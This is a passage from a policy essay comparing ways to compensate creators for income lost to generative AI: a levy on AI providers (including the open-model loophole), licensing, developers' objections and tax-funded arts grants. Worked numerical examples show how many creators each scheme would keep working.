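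A levy is even harder to collect on open models, because anyone can download the weights and run them. Open Future's proposal would exempt research and the free release of open-source models, and charge only companies that sell access to them. This would protect small developers and volunteers. But a design studio that runs a free image model on its own computers would owe nothing, even though illustrators would lose the same commissions as if it paid for a subscription. The higher the rate, the more businesses would do this. Open Future leaves the exact boundary for open models unresolved.

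Senftleben considers it possible to charge users as well, which would in principle cover the studio. But a collecting society would then have to find out what thousands of businesses generate on their own machines. West German courts refused to let GEMA check so closely on how people used tape recorders.

### Rightsholders' case for licences

Many rightsholders would rather negotiate licences. Initiative Urheberrecht, which represents German authors' and performers' organisations, told the German parliament that the constitution's protection of property includes the right to decide who may use a work. It wants developers to get consent before training, and favours a market in licences plus a payment for output. Developers would then pay twice. Senftleben regards this as a coherent choice for a legislature that puts creators' income first, but expects most legislatures to look for a balance.

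The case for licences is also economic. A negotiated price can reflect what a particular archive is worth, while a levy tends to pay by formula. The parties can also revise the price, whereas Congress left the piano-roll rate at two cents for almost 70 years. If a levy comes with free access to public content, owners have less to sell. Mensch replies that licensing would continue for uses other than training, and Open Future replies that owners can still use paywalls. But a painter who uses a paywall may lose customers who would have found the pictures online.

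Licensing leaves out most creators, because negotiating a contract with one poet costs more than the poems would add to the model's value. GPT-NL, a Dutch project to build a language model, uses only licensed material and shares the proceeds. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* describes this as reinventing a levy by contract, except that a contract cannot make the large commercial developers, who earn most of the money, take part.

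Licences also do little about displacement. As the detective novelists found, an author who refuses to license one book for training can still lose readers to a model. A levy can pay all 5,000 of those novelists if the law includes the ones who refused, but the German proposal would not include them.

### Developers' case against any charge

Technology companies object that new obligations will make AI more expensive and less available in Europe. *Copyright & AI* (Wham, 2026), an article on an industry-backed website, makes this argument against compulsory opt-out systems, but it also applies to levies. Even the German government, while proposing its charge, warned that new rules could raise the price of AI models or limit their availability.

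Whether a levy would drive away customers or AI companies depends on its rate. A 1 percent levy on a €20 subscription would raise the price by about 20 cents if the company passed on all of it. Few people would cancel over that, and few companies would leave the European market to avoid it. At 20 percent, the risk of losing customers or companies would be serious. A legislature would have to accept that serious risk to replace a large part of creators' lost income.

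Developers also object to paying for something lawful. That is a good answer to an infringement claim, but legislatures often tax lawful activities, and Mistral would accept a charge to make the law clearer. The objection to paying twice is stronger, because a company that has licensed every song in its training data would still owe the German charge on its output. Letting companies deduct licence fees from the levy would reduce the double payment and give them a reason to sign licences, but it would leave less in the fund for rightsholders without licence deals.

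Weak enforcement could undermine any of the designs. *Urheberrecht* (dts Nachrichtenagentur, 2026) reports that a justice ministry spokesman, asked how Germany would collect from Chinese providers, pointed to the coming EU consultations and gave no method. Foreign companies that didn't pay could undercut those that did. With a 1 percent levy the advantage would be small, but the fund would lose their payments.

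### Taxes and arts grants

A government could raise the same €100 million from general taxation, or about 22 cents for each of the EU's roughly 450 million people. Existing tax offices could collect it, and nobody would have to decide whether a birthday poem is original or whether a studio's model is open. There is no obvious reason to charge AI users in particular if the money funds new work that the whole public enjoys. But if it pays for developers' use of existing works, taxpayers who never use AI could fairly object to paying.

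How the money is spent probably matters more than where it comes from. Suppose 200,000 of a million creators are about to give up, and the extra yearly income that would keep them going varies evenly from nothing to €10,000. Paying all million creators €100 a year would keep only those who needed less than €100, which is 1 percent of the 200,000, or 2,000 people. That works out to €50,000 a year for each creator kept.

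The same €100 million would pay for 10,000 grants of €10,000. If an agency chose the recipients by lottery, a fifth of the grants would go to people who were about to give up, so it would keep 2,000 people from stopping, the same number as equal payments would. Grants would therefore do better than equal payments if the agency chose better than chance. If half the grants went to people who would otherwise have stopped, the agency would keep 5,000. If it somehow knew what each person needed and paid exactly that, starting with the smallest amounts, it could keep about 63,000.

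Real agencies may choose grant recipients less well than a lottery would. Established artists know how to write applications, and a committee that wants visible successes will be tempted to fund people who would have kept working without the money. A payment tied to readership needs no committee, but it gives little to a beginner who has no readers yet. A fund could split its money between grants and readership payments. France's private copying levy already works roughly this way, with a quarter set aside for cultural projects.

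A levy's strongest advantage over a grant from the budget may be that it is harder to cut, as Spanish creators learned when the state budget replaced the private copying levy. Someone deciding whether to spend three years on a novel needs to believe the money will still be there at the end. But this also makes a levy hard to end, even if it turns out that people would have written the novels without it.
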